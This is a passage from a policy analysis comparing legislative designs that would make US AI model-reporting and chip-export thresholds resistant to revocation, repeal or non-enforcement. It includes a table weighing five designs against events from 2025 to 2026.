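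Even people who want much stricter limits favour flexible thresholds. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a worldwide system that could halt large training runs. They write that regulators "should be empowered to revise thresholds quickly" and cite the European Commission's power to do so as an example. They suggest adjusting the threshold whenever a model matches earlier performance with less compute, which would normally mean lowering it.

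These recommendations seem written for a regulator who wants the threshold to follow the risk. They are less useful against a government that wants no threshold at all. Sastry and colleagues come closer to addressing this problem by calling for "substantive and procedural safeguards" on compute controls, but they are concerned with misuse of the controls, not their removal. Members of Congress have come closest to proposing a fixed minimum, in the chip bills that would freeze certain limits for a time and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which would require Congress to approve a new definition.

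### Five designs against three events

The table shows how each design, if Congress had already passed it and applied it to the thresholds then in force, would have affected the revocation of the 2023 order, the announcement that BIS would not enforce the diffusion rule, and that rule's formal repeal.

| Design | Revocation, January 2025 | Non-enforcement, May 2025 | Repeal, November 2026 | Cost if the threshold was wrong |
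|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number in the statute | Stopped | Untouched | Stopped | High, because any correction needs a new act |
| Tightening allowed, loosening barred | Stopped, if the law binds the president too | Untouched | Mostly stopped | Very high if the number was too strict |
| Loosening only with Congress's approval | Slowed or stopped | Untouched | Slowed or stopped | High if Congress does not get round to voting |
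| Loosening after evidence and a delay | Slowed | Untouched, unless the law counts it as loosening | Slowed | Low |
| Duty to enforce that courts can apply | Untouched | Stopped or cut short | Untouched | Moderate, because officials must enforce a bad rule until they repeal it |

If a permanent law had required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, Trump could not have ended the requirement by revoking an order. The Commerce Department could still have stopped asking companies for the reports or stopped punishing those that failed to file.

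This design would have been much less suitable for the diffusion rule. Congress would have had to write the 790 million TPP cap for each country and the list of 18 close allies into law. BIS could not then have moved Poland into the top group or raised a cap as demand for computing power grew. Both the repeal of November 2026 and any earlier correction would have needed an act of Congress.

A law could have let the agency choose the threshold but change it only to make it stricter, as with appliance efficiency standards. Its effect would have depended on the wording. If the law had barred only weaker "amended" standards, an administration could have argued that revoking a threshold does not amend it, as the Energy Department now argues about appliance standards. If the law had bound only the Commerce Secretary, the president could still have revoked his own order.

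A ban with no such gaps would have held every later government to the diffusion rule's caps until Congress acted. BIS would also have had to decide which changes counted as loosening. The diffusion rule relaxed controls on small orders to some countries, so the ban might have blocked part of it.

A one-way rule can also discourage an agency from being strict. Suppose officials think a threshold of 10^25 might be better than 10^26 but are not sure. They might keep 10^26 if they could never return to it after a change. A fixed maximum avoids this problem, because they could go back if the stricter threshold caught too many harmless models. The Energy Department did raise some appliance standards under its one-way rule, so such a rule does not always deter agencies. An outgoing government has the opposite incentive, because any stricter threshold it publishes in its final weeks will last.

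If loosening the threshold had required Congress's approval, the result in January 2025 would have depended on Senate procedure. Republicans held 53 Senate seats and a narrow House majority. Under a fast-track procedure requiring only a simple majority, they could probably have approved the change within weeks or months. Otherwise they would have needed seven Democratic votes in the Senate, and the reporting duty would probably have survived.

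Congress might well have approved the November 2026 repeal, because BIS combined it with tighter controls that members of both parties wanted. The law would have had to let BIS impose those controls at once while the repeal waited for a vote. If Congress neglected to vote on a repeal, a bad threshold would stay in force whatever the evidence against it.

Another design would let a government loosen a threshold only after publishing its reasons and evidence and then waiting 180 days. If Trump's officials had published theirs on his first day in office, the reporting duty would have lasted until 19 July 2025, long enough for about two more quarterly reports. If BIS had published its evidence with the repeal on 19 November 2026, the repeal would have taken effect on 18 May 2027.

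Congress would have to make an exception to the 2018 export-control act for this to work on chips. It would also have to let courts review the evidence. Otherwise, officials could publish a page of generalities and wait out the 180 days.

A determined government would still change the threshold with more than three years of its term left. In the meantime, researchers could check its evidence and Congress could intervene. If the old threshold was too strict, companies would have to comply with it for only six more months.

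**A duty to enforce the rule that courts can apply** is the only design that deals directly with what BIS did in May 2025. Congress would have to write that the Secretary "shall" enforce the rule, remove the 2018 act's bar on lawsuits, and make sure someone could sue.

Congress could give people outside the government grounds to sue over a reporting duty by requiring companies or the government to publish part of each report. In *Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998), voters challenged the election regulator's refusal to act against a lobbying group. The Supreme Court let them sue because they said they had been denied information that the law entitled them to see. Biden's reporting scheme kept everything confidential, so nobody outside the government could have made that argument.

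Courts can act quickly in such cases, as one did over the screening of coal miners. But an agency may also deny that the law covers a case. According to *Designing Agencies* (Gersen 2011), the Environmental Protection Agency insisted that it had no power over greenhouse gases, and the Food and Drug Administration said the same about tobacco for many years. A statute would have to define the models or chips it covered clearly enough for a court to reject such a denial.

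A duty to enforce would not by itself have saved the diffusion rule. BIS could have repealed it within days under the 2018 act, and a lawsuit would have given it a good reason to do so. Repeal would still have been better than 18 months in which exporters had to guess which provisions applied, because BIS would have had to decide openly what to do about Chinese-owned subsidiaries abroad.

### Combining them

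A reporting law could use several of these designs together. Congress could write the duty to report into a permanent statute and set the threshold at 10^26 operations. The agency could lower the threshold and later restore it, but could raise it above 10^26 only after publishing evidence and waiting 180 days. Courts could order the agency to collect the reports.

Under such a law, Trump could not have ended reporting by revoking an order, and the Commerce Department could not have quietly stopped collecting reports without risking a lawsuit. The department could have raised the threshold to 10^27 by late July 2025 if it had evidence that models between the old and new thresholds posed little danger. To stop it from exempting everyone by choosing 10^30, Congress would also need to limit increases, perhaps to a factor of ten in any two years, or require its own approval for larger ones.

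The same law would be riskier for chip exports, where a mistake does more harm and the right limit depends on what China can make and buy. Requiring evidence and a delay would be enough for most export thresholds, with an exception for emergencies. Congress could require its own approval only for the few decisions that are hardest to reverse, such as allowing sales of the best chips to China.

Congress would need a president willing to sign any of this, or enough votes to override a veto. De Figueiredo's model suggests that a party is most willing to protect its policies when it expects to lose power. Biden's party had that motive in late 2024, but Republicans controlled the House.
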